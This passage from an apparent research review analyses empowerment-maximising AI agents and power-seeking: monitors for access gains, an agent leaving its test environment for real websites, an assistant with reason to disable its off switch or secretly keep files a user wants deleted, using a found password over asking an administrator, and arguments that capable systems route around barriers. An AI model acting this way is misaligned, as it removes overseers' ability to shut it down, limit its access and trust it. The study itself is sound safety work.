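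Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every possibility in advance. The experiment supports this for a login that opens up most of a site. But the agent had to log in to do its assigned work, so its success is not evidence that it sought power, and such a monitor would react the same way to authorised and unauthorised access. Another result points to the same limitation. The model Qwen left the test environment for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs on one set of tasks, and its effective empowerment stayed high while it failed the tasks.

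These experiments measured influence in agents that were pursuing goals other than empowerment. None of the agents had to choose between a task and its own continued operation.

### Design choices and their costs

An AI system designed to maximise the empowerment of the people it works for, and to place no value on its own empowerment, might still have reason to disable its off switch, as in Heitzig and Potham's model. Suppose a person can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes alone and 32 with an assistant's help. A working off switch adds one outcome, which raises the person's empowerment from 5 to 5.04 bits. If the person presses it, their empowerment falls to 3 bits. An assistant that looks one step ahead would leave the switch working only if it estimated the chance of a press at the next step to be below about 2 per cent.

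Maximising a person's options can also conflict with doing what they ask. Someone who wants to keep one of eight drafts and delete the rest gives up 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant designed only to maximise the person's empowerment would have reason to refuse or secretly keep copies. The designer must also decide whose empowerment counts when people's options conflict, and what the person is supposed to be able to sense.

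Shortening the horizon is simpler. An empowerment-maximising agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown that lies beyond its horizon, and Krakovna and Kramar's result gives a comparable effect for agents with other goals. Their proof counts a state as an alternative to shutdown only if the agent's expected discounted number of visits exceeds one. For a state in which the agent can remain, this means reaching it within 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, 22 steps at 0.9, and one step at 0.5. An agent with a lower discount factor therefore has fewer qualifying alternatives, though it may still have some.

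An agent with a short horizon will be bad at long tasks and will neglect slow repairs. If it is a software agent, it may also favour the wrong kind of repair. Asking an administrator to restore a tool may take many steps, so the request achieves nothing within a one-step horizon, while the password in the file works immediately. An agent with a longer horizon would see some value in asking, although it might still prefer the greater access that the password gives.

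The designer could instead put the agent's own hardware and software beyond its reach. If the agent has no action that affects its body or its off switch, neither objective can lead it to change them. People would then have to carry out all the maintenance, including routine work such as renewing expired tokens. If the designer only makes the agent's model treat its body as fixed, the agent might delete its own credentials while clearing disk space, because the model predicts no loss.

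Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop a capable system from changing itself. He argues that if the change would serve its goals, the system will treat a barrier as another problem to solve. In his view, making the system averse to changing its own code would not help either, because it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden work. He is reasoning about future systems without experiments, and he assumes that the system can find a way around the barrier. But even when a software agent is not trying to get around a barrier, it is hard to draw a boundary between what it may and may not change. Its tools, memory and permissions are often files and settings on the same computers it manages, and an agent that can write and run programs can create new actuators as part of its ordinary work.
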